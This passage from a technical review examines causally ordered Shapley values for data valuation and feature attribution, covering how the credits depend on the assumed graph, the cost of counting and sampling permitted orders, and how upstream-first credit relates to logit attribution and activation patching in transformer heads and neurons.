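| Generated images | 0.495 | 0.206 | 0.241 | 0.359 | 0.095 | 0.115 |
| Copies | 0.085 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 0.074 | −0.005 | 0.002 |
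| Mislabelled copies | 0.018 | −0.014 | −0.009 | 0.032 | 0.004 | −0.003 |

The Shapley value gives the copier nearly as much credit as the owner, and even mislabelled copies receive some. Using the causal order raises the owner's share of the total from 12% to 65% on MNIST and from 15% to 79% on CIFAR-10. Because all the originals join first, the rule for block totals makes the owner's credit equal to what the originals achieve alone, whatever the weights.

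The copier's credit is close to zero, and its sign is uncertain because the standard deviation across ten repetitions is about as large as the credit. A copy is also not quite a null player in this experiment. The classifier uses 20 neighbours, but the owner supplies only ten images per class, so at first at least half of the neighbours must come from the wrong classes. Duplicates help fill these places. Lee and colleagues find that both kinds of copies, even the mislabelled ones, tend to raise accuracy when few other images are present. The copier's small total therefore combines gains in early positions with losses in later ones.

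The weighted columns use a weight of 32 for altered images, 1,024 for both kinds of copies and 1 for everything else. On MNIST, the credit for altered images falls by 41%, and their provider drops from second to fifth, although the gap between fourth and fifth is within the noise. Most of the lost credit goes to the generated images. Lee and colleagues chose the weights partly because they expected the altered images to be less useful for the test set, so some of the fall reflects that expectation. A data seller could reasonably object to a price that depends on it.

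### Varying the assumed order

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the causal order before computing the credits, so the results cannot test whether the order was right. A wrong order would have produced credits that add up to the same total. The researchers based the order on common sense for the census data, time for the EEGs, a view of cancer biology for the genes, and their own records for the images.

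Researchers can measure how much the credits depend on the order. Lee and colleagues did this by repeating the census experiment with a similar network and two different graphs. The first was the graph Frye and colleagues used. Lee and colleagues then asked ChatGPT whether that graph was reasonable, and built the second from the 26 arrows it proposed instead. The new graph orders the later features among themselves, for example putting education before occupation and marital status before relationship. It also drops four of the original requirements, because race and native country no longer have to precede marital status or relationship. The credits changed noticeably between the two graphs. Lee and colleagues make no causal claim for the second graph, so the comparison doesn't establish which credits are better.

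They then changed the second graph one arrow at a time, deleting 12 arrows in turn and trying 20 additions. They measured each shift as the length of the vector of changes in credit divided by the length of the original credit vector. Most single changes shifted the credits by less than 5%, and the old and new credits had a correlation above 0.97. Changing a few of the arrows shifted the credits much more, as did cutting the graph into two halves. Users can check those arrows with an expert first. A small shift means that these credits hardly depend on an arrow, but it isn't evidence that the arrow is right.

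Lee and colleagues call their other test priority sweeping. It keeps the graph fixed and varies one feature's weight from 1/256 to 256, which moves the feature from the earliest positions the graph allows to the latest. Age, sex and race lose credit as they move later, while native country, relationship and occupation gain credit, which means they contribute more when other features are already present. Marital status and capital loss are among the most stable features, and native country and relationship are the least stable.

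The credit given to some features doesn't change in a single direction. Capital gain, for instance, gets slightly more credit at both extremes than in between. It adds about 0.017 to accuracy when marital status is already known and capital loss is not, 0.020 when the reverse is true, and about 0.018 when both or neither are known. With equal weights, the 0.017 case occurs in 39% of orders and the 0.020 case in only 4%, so moving capital gain to either end raises its average. The differences are tiny, but testing only two settings could miss this kind of change in the middle.

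Lee and colleagues' generalised method adds a second sweep, over the penalty β for breaking an arrow. They suggest raising β from zero until the credits stop changing, and varying the penalty and the individual weights separately and together. Varying them together can reveal double counting, such as when a user draws an arrow to put the copier last and also gives the copier a large weight for the same reason. They applied the method to groups of language models, taking the pairwise priorities from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Changing the balance between these priorities and the individual weights substantively changed the models' credits.

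## The cost of computing values over permitted orders

Varying arrows and weights one at a time, as Lee and colleagues do, means computing the credits dozens of times, so the time each computation takes matters. A causal order leaves fewer orders to average over, but this doesn't make the work easier, because nobody computes an ordinary Shapley value by going through all n! orders. With a few players, one uses a formula that sums over coalitions, but under a causal order the coalition weights no longer have a simple formula in general. With many players, one shuffles them some thousands of times and averages their contributions, but most shuffles put some player before one of its causes.

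Permitting fewer orders doesn't in itself reduce the number of samples needed for a given accuracy, because the error of a sampled average depends on how many orders one draws and how much the contributions vary between them.

### Counting the permitted orders

Under the upstream-first value, player i's weight for joining S is the share of permitted orders in which the players before i are exactly the members of S. Computing this share exactly means counting permitted orders. This problem is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions. No known algorithm solves it in time that grows only as a power of n, and finding one would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Huber (2025) notes in *Generating uniform linear extensions using few random bits* that the problem remains #P-complete even when no three players form a chain.

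Permitted orders are easy to count when each player has at most one direct cause. An order is then permitted if every player comes first in the group made up of itself and its descendants. In a random order of all n players, a player comes first in its group of size s with probability 1/s, independently of the other players. The number of permitted orders is therefore n! divided by the product of the group sizes. If the only arrow among three players runs from A to B, leaving C unconnected, there are 6/2 = 3 permitted orders. Van de Wiel and colleagues use a related shortcut for graphs with parts that have no arrows between them. They count the orders within each part and multiply by the number of ways to interleave the parts. In the same example, A and B have one order and C can go in any of three places, which again gives 3.

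Sampling permitted orders can give the wrong credits if the orders aren't equally likely to be drawn. Repeatedly picking a player at random from those whose ancestors have all joined gives CAB probability 1/2, and ABC and ACB only 1/4 each. In the 25-point game, the average credits then converge to 5.75 for B and 12.25 for C instead of 6.33 and 11.67, so drawing more orders doesn't remove the error.

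To correct this, the procedure should weight each candidate by the number of permitted orders that start with it. Two orders start with A and one starts with C, so the procedure should pick A with probability 2/3. Each of the three orders then has probability 1/3. Companeetz and colleagues sample in this way, but the method requires counting orders at every step, so it is practical only when they can be counted efficiently.

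### A causal order that removes the hard part

Companeetz and colleagues prove that, in one setting, a causal order can make an intractable calculation tractable. In a naive Bayes distribution, one root feature influences all the others, which are independent of each other once the root is known. For example, age might influence several otherwise unrelated test results. Under the conditional value function, ordinary Shapley values are #P-hard to compute for such a distribution, even if the model uses only one feature.

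When the same network also serves as the causal graph, the upstream-first value can be computed in polynomial time for any family of models exactly when the ordinary Shapley value can be computed in polynomial time for independent features. Decision trees meet this condition, but neural networks in general do not.

The proof uses the fact that the root comes first in every permitted order. The root's credit is therefore v(root) − v(∅), the difference between two average outputs. Once the root is fixed at its observed value, the other features are independent and can join in any order, so their credits are ordinary Shapley values in a game with independent features. For the converse, independent features are a special case of naive Bayes in which the root influences nothing. Treating each of the n features as the root in turn and averaging the resulting credits gives the Shapley value, because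 each feature comes first equally often and all orders of the rest are equally likely.

The causal order here reduces the number of orders only from n! to (n − 1)!, and it leaves slightly more than half of the coalitions. More importantly, it removes the coalitions that contain other features but not the root. In those coalitions, every known feature changes the probabilities of the root's values and, through them, those of all the other features.

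The theorem does not cover the most familiar use of naive Bayes, in which the root is the outcome to be predicted rather than a feature. The features then have no arrows between them, and there is no root to put first.

### Grouping orders by who came before

For other trees, Companeetz and colleagues group the orders by which features come before x, the feature being credited. Every order in a group gives x the same contribution, so they compute that contribution once and multiply it by the number of orders in the group. The ancestors of x always come before it and its descendants always come after it, so the groups differ only in which unrelated features come before x.

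Counting the groups starts at the leaves of each unrelated branch and works up. A leaf is either ahead of x or not, which gives two possibilities. For a branch headed by a feature y, there is one possibility if y is not ahead of x, since nothing below y can then be ahead of x either. If y is ahead of x, the branches directly below it can vary independently, so the number of possibilities is the product of theirs. The total for the branch is one plus that product, and the number of groups is the product of the totals for all the unrelated branches.

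How much this saves depends on the shape of the tree. If two chains of ten features hang from a common root, there are 184,756 permitted orders but only 11 groups for each feature on a chain. If a root has 19 direct effects and no other descendants, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ orders and 262,144 groups for each effect. Companeetz and colleagues prove that a tree with depth h and l leaves has at most h^l + 1 groups per feature. They conclude that the number is small for shallow trees, which is true when the number of leaves is fixed. But a shallow tree with many features usually has many leaves, and the number of leaves is the exponent in the bound.

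One test of the method used Child, a published medical network, with some arrows removed to make it a polytree, a graph with no loops even when the arrows' directions are ignored. The resulting graph has 7.41 × 10¹¹ permitted orders but only about 2,003 groups per feature on average, and finding all the groups took less than a second. The groups depend only on the graph, so a user can reuse them when the model changes. Comparing the number of orders with the number of groups somewhat overstates the saving in evaluations of v, because a program that went through the orders one by one could also store v for each coalition and reuse it. The method's main advantage is that it counts the orders in each group without listing them.

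Companeetz and colleagues also sampled orders from the same network with the corrected procedure. With 1,000 orders, the average relative error was about 8%, and the largest relative errors were in very small credits. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the error to 1% would take roughly 64,000 orders. Drawing 30,000 took 11 seconds, so this is practical for this network.

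Both methods work only on certain causal graphs. The grouping algorithm requires a rooted tree in which no feature has more than one direct cause. The counting algorithm behind the sampler allows a feature to have several direct causes but requires a polytree, and it slows down when a feature has many neighbours. Neither works if A influences D through both B and C, a common pattern in causal graphs.

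### Swapping neighbours

For general graphs, Companeetz and colleagues turn to a random walk through the permitted orders, and Lee and colleagues use a walk of this kind for the priority-aware value. It works as follows:

1. Start with any permitted order π.
2. Pick a place k at random from 1 to n − 1, and look at the players in places k and k + 1.
3. If one of them is an ancestor of the other, leave the order as it is.
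4. Otherwise, let π′ be the order with these two players swapped, and move to it with probability min{1, p(π′)/p(π)}. If the move fails, stay at π.
5. Repeat from step 2. Discard the early orders, which still depend on the starting point, and then keep one order at regular intervals.

The probability p is a product over all n places, but Lee and colleagues prove that nearly all of it cancels in the ratio, leaving the average weight of the players admissible in place k before the swap divided by the same average after it. Suppose C has weight 3, A and B each have weight 1, and the walk is at ABC. Swapping B and C changes which players could come last among the first two. Before the swap, only B could, so the average weight is 1. Afterwards, either A or C could, so the average is 2. The walk therefore accepts the swap with probability 1/2, which agrees with the probabilities of 0.6 for ABC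 and 0.3 for ACB given earlier.

With this rule, the walk has the right distribution in the long run if the graph has at least one arrow. Swaps of unconnected neighbours can turn any permitted order into any other, and the arrow makes the walk pause now and then. Without arrows and with equal weights, the walk would accept every swap, so two players would alternate between AB and BA forever. Huber describes the standard version of the walk, which avoids this by swapping with probability 1/2. (A plain shuffle is enough in that case anyway.)

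For equal weights, Wilson proved in *Mixing times of lozenge tiling and card shuffling Markov chains* that the standard walk needs at most on the order of n³ log n steps to become nearly independent of its starting order, and that some graphs require that many. The variant that Companeetz and colleagues implemented picks places near the middle more often but has a bound of the same order; it is described in the survey *Rapidly Mixing Markov Chains* (2016). Huber's own algorithm produces exactly uniform orders. Alongside the walk, it tracks the latest position each player could still occupy, and it stops when every starting order would lead to the same result. It takes at most 2.75 n³ ln n operations on average, or about 41 million for 144 players.

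The preprint *Optimal mixing of random-to-random shuffling on linear extensions* (Wang, 2026) proves a faster rate for a walk with longer moves. Each move picks two places at random and moves the player in the first towards the second through a series of swaps. If that player meets another player it may not pass, it stops and the blocking player continues in its place. Once the table of which players precede which has been built, the walk takes on the order of n² log n operations to mix.

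None of these bounds covers unequal weights. Lee and colleagues instead measured how quickly the walk settles, using artificial graphs with 5 to 25 players and weights of up to 1,024. The number of steps grew roughly as n², and the weights made little difference. However, they used a lenient criterion, considering the walk settled once the probability that one player precedes another was within 0.25 of its correct value for every pair.

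The speed matters in their image experiments, which have 800 players. They discarded the first 100,000 steps and then kept one order in every 10,000, until they had 10,000 orders. If the walk needs about n² steps, here 640,000, to become nearly independent of its earlier position, successive orders in the sample were very similar, and the whole run would contain only about as much information as 150 independent orders. The reported spread is consistent with this estimate. On MNIST, the standard deviations of the providers' credits were at most 0.0004 for the Shapley value. They were also small for a two-layer approximation of the same graph, which one can sample by shuffling, but were mostly between 0.002 and 0.006 for the upstream-first value. Some of the uncertainty about the copier's credit may therefore come from the sampler and not from the data.

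### Layered networks

If every player in one layer precedes every player in the next, one can sample an order by shuffling each layer separately and then joining the layers in sequence. This makes every permitted order equally likely without a random walk. Lee and colleagues prove that, with individual weights, the distribution splits into one independent part per layer, so one can run the weighted lottery within each layer.

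A network with 12 layers of 12 attention heads has 144!, or about 10²⁵⁰, possible orders of its heads. Requiring earlier layers to come first reduces this to (12!)¹², or about 10¹⁰⁴. That is still too many to go through, so anyone working with whole orders has to sample. Drawing random orders of all the heads and keeping the permitted ones wouldn't work, since only about one in 10¹⁴⁶ would qualify.

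The causal order greatly reduces the number of coalitions. An ancestor-closed coalition consists of some complete layers and any subset of the next one. Each of the 12 layers has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, but the coalition that ends at each of the 11 boundaries between layers is counted twice, so there are 12 × 4,096 − 11 = 49,141 coalitions. Without the causal order there would be 2¹⁴⁴, about 2 × 10⁴³. Within a layer, the weights are the ordinary Shapley weights for 12 players, with all earlier layers already present. An exact calculation is therefore possible if v can be evaluated 49,141 times, which takes less than 14 hours at one second per evaluation.

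Sampling doesn't always save computation. Each sampled order passes through 132 coalitions other than the layer boundaries, so about 370 orders require as many evaluations as the exact calculation if the program doesn't store any values. But a layer of 32 heads has about 4.3 billion subsets, which makes sampling the only practical option.

### The cost of evaluating v

The running time has two parts, drawing orders and evaluating v, and either can be the larger. The random walk needs only the graph and the weights, so it never evaluates v. In the Child experiments, v was also fast to evaluate, because one can compute a decision tree's average output exactly and quickly when the features follow a polytree. For a general Bayesian network, computing even a single value of v can be #P-hard, so one has to estimate it. Companeetz and colleagues prove that the total error is at most the sum of the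 error in v and the error from sampling orders.

According to Jullum and colleagues, the *shapr* package uses the causal graph to list the permitted coalitions, then uses all of them or a sample, so it doesn't need to sample whole orders. Asymmetric values work with all of the package's methods for estimating the conditional value function, but causal Shapley values work only with the methods based on random draws.

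When v takes a lot of compute to evaluate, the linearity axiom can reduce the number of evaluations needed. Lee and colleagues fit a simple approximation to v, with one term for each player and one for each pair not ordered by the graph. They calculate the approximation's credits with a formula and sample orders only to estimate the credits for the difference between v and the approximation. In their simulations with up to 512 players, this reduced the error at the same budget. With 2,048 players, fitting the approximation could take tens of gigabytes of memory, and it sometimes used so much of the budget that plain sampling was more accurate.

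The gap between the two costs was widest when the players were 20 language models, in the study that introduced Lee and colleagues' generalised value. Evaluating one coalition takes 320 model calls, in which a separate language model merges the members' answers to 80 two-part prompts and grades the results. Evaluating every coalition afresh across 19 settings of the priorities would have taken on the order of 10⁸ calls. Changing the priorities changes the probabilities of the orders but not v, so a stored value remains valid in every setting. Storing values and reweighting orders already drawn for a neighbouring setting reduced the number of distinct evaluations by a factor of 5.4.

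## Upstream-first credit among layers, heads and neurons

The causal graphs in the experiments so far were judgements about the world, and some may be wrong. A neural network's graph is known, because its program specifies which components take input from which. No hidden variable links two components, and an experimenter can set any component's output directly. However, the objection about arrows of zero strength is more serious here, because the program allows many connections that training may have left almost unused.

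### The order of computation in a transformer

Current language models are transformers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of that token. Every layer adds to the stream twice. Its attention heads go first, gathering information from the same position and earlier ones, and then a feed-forward block of several thousand neurons adds its own output. Leaving out some rescaling, Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, writes a layer as

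h = x + Attention(x), x′ = h + FeedForward(h),

where x is the stream before the layer and x′ the stream after it. After the last layer, the network rescales the stream at the final position and converts it into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

The heads in one layer all take x as input, so none of them precedes another. The feed-forward block takes h, which includes the heads' outputs, so it comes after them. Neurons within a block have no order among themselves, and everything in one layer precedes everything in the next. In the GPT-NeoX family, however, the heads and the feed-forward block in a layer both take x as input, as Oskin notes, so neither precedes the other.

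The causal order is less strict if the players are components at particular token positions. In a language model, information moves between positions only through attention, and only from earlier positions to later ones. A component therefore has to precede one in another layer only if its layer is earlier and its position is the same or earlier. For example, a model with two layers of one head each, applied to a two-token text, has four players, A₁ and A₂ for the first layer's head at each token and B₁ and B₂ for the second layer's. Five orderings of these players are possible. In one of them, A₁B₁A₂B₂, B₁ joins before the first layer is complete, so shuffling each layer separately would miss that ordering.

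GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks. Its architecture orders all but 792 of the 12,090 pairs of these components, whether or not the later component uses the earlier one. If two heads in different layers do separate jobs that a later component combines, ordering by depth gives their whole interaction dividend to the deeper head, even though neither head depends on the other. One remedy is to keep only the arrows that an experiment confirms. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a suitable method, path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another.

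### Shapley values for components so far

*Neuron ranking* (2019) was an early paper to compute Shapley values for neurons. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied the idea to large image classifiers. One of these, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters, each a group of neurons that detects one pattern anywhere in an image. The value of a coalition of filters is the network's accuracy when every filter outside it gives its average output. Removing the 10 filters with the highest credit lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

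Ghorbani and Zou shuffle filters from all layers together and list symmetry among the properties they want credit to have. With most small coalitions of filters, the network is too damaged to classify anything, so their algorithm saves time by stopping early. It removes filters from the full network in random order until accuracy falls below a threshold, then counts all remaining contributions as zero.

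The upstream-first value would change their results drastically. A network with no shortcuts around its layers is like the chain of components described earlier, so the last layer would get all the credit, and the method could never identify a critical filter in an earlier layer.

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, credit the 144 heads in each of two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for judging which of two sentences is grammatical. They compute separate credits for each of 67 grammatical constructions and find that related constructions tend to rely on the same heads. Their sampled orders also ignore the layers. To save time, they stop evaluating an order once fewer than half the heads remain. Every head is still evaluated in some of the random orders, but with upstream-first orders the evaluated half would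 always be layers 7 to 12, leaving the first six layers without any credit.

Some studies from 2026 use players that have no order among themselves, so the Shapley value and the upstream-first value coincide. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) divides a single head's contribution among its queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and its values, which determine what it copies from there. It runs the head with all eight combinations of clean and corrupted versions of these three channels. Heads that copy the answer to the output depend mostly on their queries, while heads that direct other heads depend mostly on their keys. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) averages over all orders of switching groups of internal concept variables from one input's values to another's.

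The third study, *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026), considers only coalitions of heads within one layer. It reports that the most important heads in TinyLlama, a 22-layer language model, lie in layers 8 to 16. But it defines a coalition's value as the entropy of the positions its heads attend to most, which measures variety rather than performance. The calculation also has two problems. The formula for a pair's dividend has the opposite sign from the paper's general definition, so sharing information with other heads raises a head's score when it should lower it. And nearly all the pair dividends for BERT are about 6.215, the natural logarithm of the number of examples (500). The estimate takes this value whenever every example produces a different pattern in each head, whether or not the heads are related. The study is therefore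 weak evidence about where important heads lie.

No published study seems to have calculated Shapley values for a network's components by adding them only in the order of computation. Companeetz and colleagues, like van de Wiel and colleagues, apply asymmetric Shapley values to input features. For components, one can calculate the credit the rule would assign and compare it with measurements that researchers made for other purposes.

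### Switching off the later layers

Let v(S) be the logit of the predicted token when we set every component outside S to zero. If S is the first k layers, the later layers add nothing, so the stream after layer k goes straight to the final conversion. Interpretability researchers often read intermediate states this way, a method called the logit lens. By the rule for block totals, the credit of layer k is therefore the logit-lens reading after layer k minus the reading after layer k − 1.

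A similar argument gives the credit of each component. When component i joins, everything upstream of it is already running, so its input and output are the same as in the intact network. Nothing downstream of it is running, so its output affects only the final conversion. If one fixes the rescaling in that conversion at its value in the intact network, the conversion is linear and i adds the same amount in every permitted order:

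φ(i) = ⟨cᵢ, d⟩.

Here cᵢ is what i adds to the stream at the final position in the intact network, d is the direction that raises the logit, and the brackets stand for the inner product. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, call this quantity by its standard name, direct logit attribution. So in this case the upstream-first value requires no averaging over orders. A single run of the network gives the credit of every head and every neuron, replacing the tens of thousands of evaluations calculated earlier.

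The formula assumes that the feed-forward blocks are players too. If they always run, as in Fekete and Bjerva's experiments, their outputs change in response to each head that joins. The formula also assumes that the rescaling is fixed. If the rescaling changes with the stream's length, a layer can lose credit for an addition that has nothing to do with the answer. Suppose the stream has length 10 and gives the right token a logit of 6. A layer adds a vector of length 10 that is at right angles to the stream and contributes nothing to that token's logit. The stream's length grows to 14.1, the rescaling shrinks the logit to 4.2, and the layer's credit is −1.8.

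With either kind of rescaling, a component that only prepares input for later ones gets little or no credit. For example, the one-layer transformer in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) produces an abort signal when the last step of a planned path is invalid. Whether the step is valid depends on the previous node, and only attention can bring that information to the current position. Yet the feed-forward block directly contributes +29.6 to an abort logit of 29.0, while the attention heads and the input encoding together contribute −0.68. Swapping the previous node to make the step valid lowers the feed-forward contribution to +1.5 but changes the rest only to −1.15. The upstream-first value would therefore give attention almost no credit, even though the answer depends on it.

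Oskin's measurements suggest the same for deeper networks. In a 12-layer model that he trained with the GPT-2 small architecture, the stream begins to point towards the predicted token only at layer eight. The layers before that would together get little credit, or even negative credit. If the players are components at particular positions, a component at an earlier token gets exactly zero, because it can affect the final position only through later attention heads.

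### What the corrupted prompt leaves intact

Restoration, by contrast, can credit an early component for its effect through later ones. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising and illustrate it with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize".

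They replace both words with random ones and find that restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring "Prize" back, while restoring the head's is not. The head supplies "Nobel", but the neuron also needs "Peace", which is still missing. Other corrupted prompts lead to different credits:

| Words replaced | Restoring the head alone | Restoring the neuron alone | Upstream-first (head, neuron) | Shapley (head, neuron) |
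|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | fails | works | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Only "Nobel" | works | works | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Only "Peace" | fails | works | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The head gets all the credit only in the second row, where everything else the neuron depends on is intact. Under restoration, going first helps an upstream component if restoring that component alone is enough to trigger the later steps. When several upstream components are needed together, the one that completes the set gets the credit. The first and third rows show the extreme case, in which the missing piece is not a player, so no component before the neuron can complete the set.

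If the encoded input words were also players, they would receive all the credit and the network's components would receive none, because the words come before everything else and restoring them turns the corrupted run into the clean one. The components' credits therefore depend on how much of the input the researcher corrupts and on where the list of players begins.

A prompt pair's narrowness can also be useful. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that distinguish the two people. It doesn't find those that establish that the answer should be a country, because their outputs are the same in both runs. Zero ablation credits both kinds.

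### Which components are redundant?

The opposite experiment, noising, starts with a clean run and replaces a component's output with its output on the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour needs that component. Running both experiments on two components shows how the components interact, and therefore which one an upstream-first rule would favour. In the table, component A is in an earlier layer than component B.

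| Structure | Restoring one alone | Corrupting one alone | Full credit under ablation | Full credit under restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | works | does no harm | A | A |
| Both are needed, side by side | fails | does harm | B | B |
| A acts only through B | works | does harm | B | A |

In the first two rows, the credit depends only on depth. If training had swapped the layers of A and B, the other one would have received the credit. The Shapley value gives each of them one half, which seems fairer because no signal passes between them. The third row is the chain from earlier, where the credit depends on the value function.

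Researchers have found the first structure, or something close to it, in language models. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Alice". Heads called name movers copy the name to the output. If you ablate a name mover, a backup head that was doing little before takes over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this self-repair made up about 0.7 of the lost effect.

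Suppose a main head raises a logit by 1, and a later backup head raises it by 0.7 if the main head is absent and by nothing otherwise. Then v(main) = 1, v(backup) = 0.7 and v(both) = 1. The upstream-first value gives the main head 1 and the backup 0, the Shapley value gives them 0.65 and 0.35, and the downstream-first value gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Removing only the main head would lower the logit by 0.3, which understates the head's importance. The upstream-first value avoids this because it is calculated without ever using the backup's effect when the main head is absent. Its credits are right for identifying which head produces the effect in the intact network, but misleading for predicting the effect of deleting a head.

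Self-repair also appears when one removes many components at once. Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest direct contributors to a prediction. The logit fell by only 42%, 50% and 47%, respectively, of the sum of their direct contributions, because the remaining components changed their outputs. That sum is also the total of the removed components' upstream-first values under zero ablation, so those values added up to about twice the actual drop in the logit.

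The shortfall isn't proof of backup components, because a later component that dampens an earlier one would produce the same result. Removing the earlier component leaves the later one with nothing to dampen. Path patching can distinguish some of these cases, since it tests direct and indirect connections separately.

Oskin also warns that the raw logit can be a poor measure of damage. Removing components reduces the stream's magnitude, so the final rescaling enlarges all the logits together. An alternative measure is the margin, the predicted token's lead over its closest rival. In the released GPT-2, a removal typically helps by one measure and hurts by the other in 39% of cases, compared with 3% in Oskin's own model. Because an upstream-first calculation switches off whole layers, the margin would be the safer choice of v.

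### Too much credit for the late layers

In the same model, the later half of the layers gets about twice as much direct contribution as the earlier half. Removing the top 16 contributors in the later half changes 32% of predictions, and removing the top 16 in the earlier half changes 29%. The gap should be much larger if direct contribution measured causal importance, so Oskin concludes that the method gives the late layers too much credit. He reports a factor of 0.53 with 16 components and 0.65 with 64, which appears to be the ratio of the two halves' effects, later to earlier, divided by the ratio of their credits.

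Direct contributions are upstream-first values under zero ablation, so Oskin's measurement applies to the upstream-first rule, although he made it for another purpose. It comes from a single model, and he adds that other models do not always show the same pattern. It also compares two different quantities. Removing an early component also removes its effect through later ones, while its direct contribution excludes that effect. The late layers do add most of the final signal, but their credit does not show that the network could more easily do without the early ones.

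In eleven models from other developers, the last quarter of the layers contains 55% to 93% of the components that together make up nine tenths of a prediction's logit. Oskin also searched for small sets of components that still produce the same token when he sets all others at that position to zero. These sets are less concentrated in the late layers, with 28% to 76% of their members in the last quarter. The direct credits leave out the upstream sources of each component's input. When he removes a component's main sources, its activation falls by two thirds, while removing the same number of random upstream components leaves it unchanged. In GPT-2, 81 components directly account for nine tenths of a typical prediction, but tracing their sources back to the start raises the number to 984.

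In *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that find formulas to fit data, direct logit attribution consistently selected larger sets of components than patching did, and many of those components were unnecessary. The paper acknowledges that the cut-off for including a component was arbitrary.

A cut-off is hard to choose because large credits of opposite sign can cancel. Efficiency guarantees that the credits add up to the right total, but it doesn't keep them small. In Oskin's model, the negative contributions are typically twenty times as large as the net total, so the positive ones are twenty-one times as large. When components are ranked by contribution, the top 53 reach nine tenths of the net total, but it takes 11,974 to reach nine tenths of the positive total. A component's percentage of the credit therefore means little unless the report specifies which total it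 uses.

### Intact inputs and artificial baselines

Under ablation, following the order of computation gives every component that runs all its usual inputs, because each coalition is ancestor-closed. This is an advantage regardless of which components get more credit. In Ghorbani and Zou's random coalitions, a filter often gets inputs from layers with large parts missing, so its contribution partly reflects how it behaves in a broken network. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, warns that zero ablation takes a network outside its normal range by construction. With upstream-first orders, this happens only in the final conversion, which gets an unfinished stream.

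Under restoration, upstream-first order also keeps credit from depending on how finely one divides the network. The Shapley value splits credit equally along a chain of relays, so counting one relay as two lowers the credit of the others. The upstream-first value credits only the first relay. But it also gives no credit to a later component that does difficult work on the signal, because that component would have done the work anyway once its input was right. Under ablation, the downstream component instead gets credit for the upstream work as well as its own.

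The choice of baseline output matters too. If bᵢ is the fixed output that replaces component i when it is outside the coalition, the formula for its credit becomes

φ(i) = ⟨cᵢ − bᵢ, d⟩.

A component that adds the same vector on every prompt gets credit for that vector under a zero baseline but none under an average baseline, where its output cᵢ equals the baseline bᵢ. If the baseline comes from a corrupted prompt, a component gets credit only for the difference between its outputs on the two prompts. None of these baselines credits a component for its effect on later components, because bᵢ changes only what the component itself adds.

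Oskin tried using a linear map as the baseline for each layer, instead of a fixed vector. He fitted each map to predict the stream after the layer from the stream before it. These maps account for about 74% of what a typical layer adds. With one layer replaced by its map, the model still predicts the same token 92% of the time at the median. Using such maps for the layers outside a coalition would let an early layer get credit for information that the maps carry forward, but not for information that later layers have to process in a more complicated way. This would be a compromise between ablation and restoration, but the credits would depend on the fitted maps as well as on the network.

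When Oskin removed only a small set of components, replacing their outputs with zeros, averages or outputs from other inputs changed nearly the same predictions, to within seven percentage points. This suggests that the choice of baseline matters little in ordinary ablation. But an upstream-first calculation for an early layer switches off nearly the whole network, so there is less reason to expect the choice to be harmless there.

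### Giving credit to connections

The conflict between ablation and restoration arises because each component gets only one number. In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) avoid it by crediting the arrows of a graph instead of its nodes. They developed the method for input features. In their example, a model predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season influences rain and sprinkler use, and both make the pavement wet. They object that asymmetric Shapley values give all the credit to the season, although turning off the sprinkler could change the prediction. They also object that the causal Shapley values of Heskes and co-authors make the season share its credit with its own effects.

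Their players are messages along the arrows. At first, every node has its value from a background case. Activating an arrow sends its source's current value to its target, which then updates. Until then, the target uses the source's background value, even if the source has changed. An arrow's credit is the average change in the output when it becomes active. In effect, each change has to reach the output before the next one starts.

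Wang and colleagues adapt efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom to arrows and add a fourth axiom, boundary consistency. A boundary is any cut that separates the sources of the graph from its output. The credits of the arrows crossing a boundary must add up to the whole change in the output, and an arrow that crosses two boundaries must have the same credit in both. Describing a later part of the system in more detail therefore can't change the credit of the arrows before it.

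For small circuits whose effects add up, the credits can be calculated from the effects of the cuts. The first row shows a pure relay. In the second, A contributes 0.3 directly and 0.7 through B, as in the earlier bypass example. In the third, B reduces A's output from 1 to 0.6.

| Circuit | A → output | A → B | B → output | Sum of A's outgoing arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
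| Bypass | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Dampening | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

The arrows into the output have the same credits that upstream-first ablation would give. Wang and colleagues define a node's credit as the sum of the credits on its outgoing arrows. For A, this sum is its total effect, which equals its upstream-first credit under restoration. In the dampening circuit, the table contains both figures an engineer might want, 1 for what A adds directly and 0.6 for what the network would lose without A. But these node credits no longer add up to the output. In the relay, A and B each get 1 because the same signal crosses both their arrows. Anyone who needs to divide a fixed sum, such as a payment, still has to choose a single cut.

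In a transformer, deactivating an arrow amounts to path patching, with the corrupted prompt as the background case. GPT-2 small has 11,298 arrows between its heads and feed-forward blocks, and roughly three times as many if queries, keys and values count separately. Wang and colleagues did not test their method on a graph this large, and averaging over the orders in which messages could travel along all the arrows would require heavy sampling.

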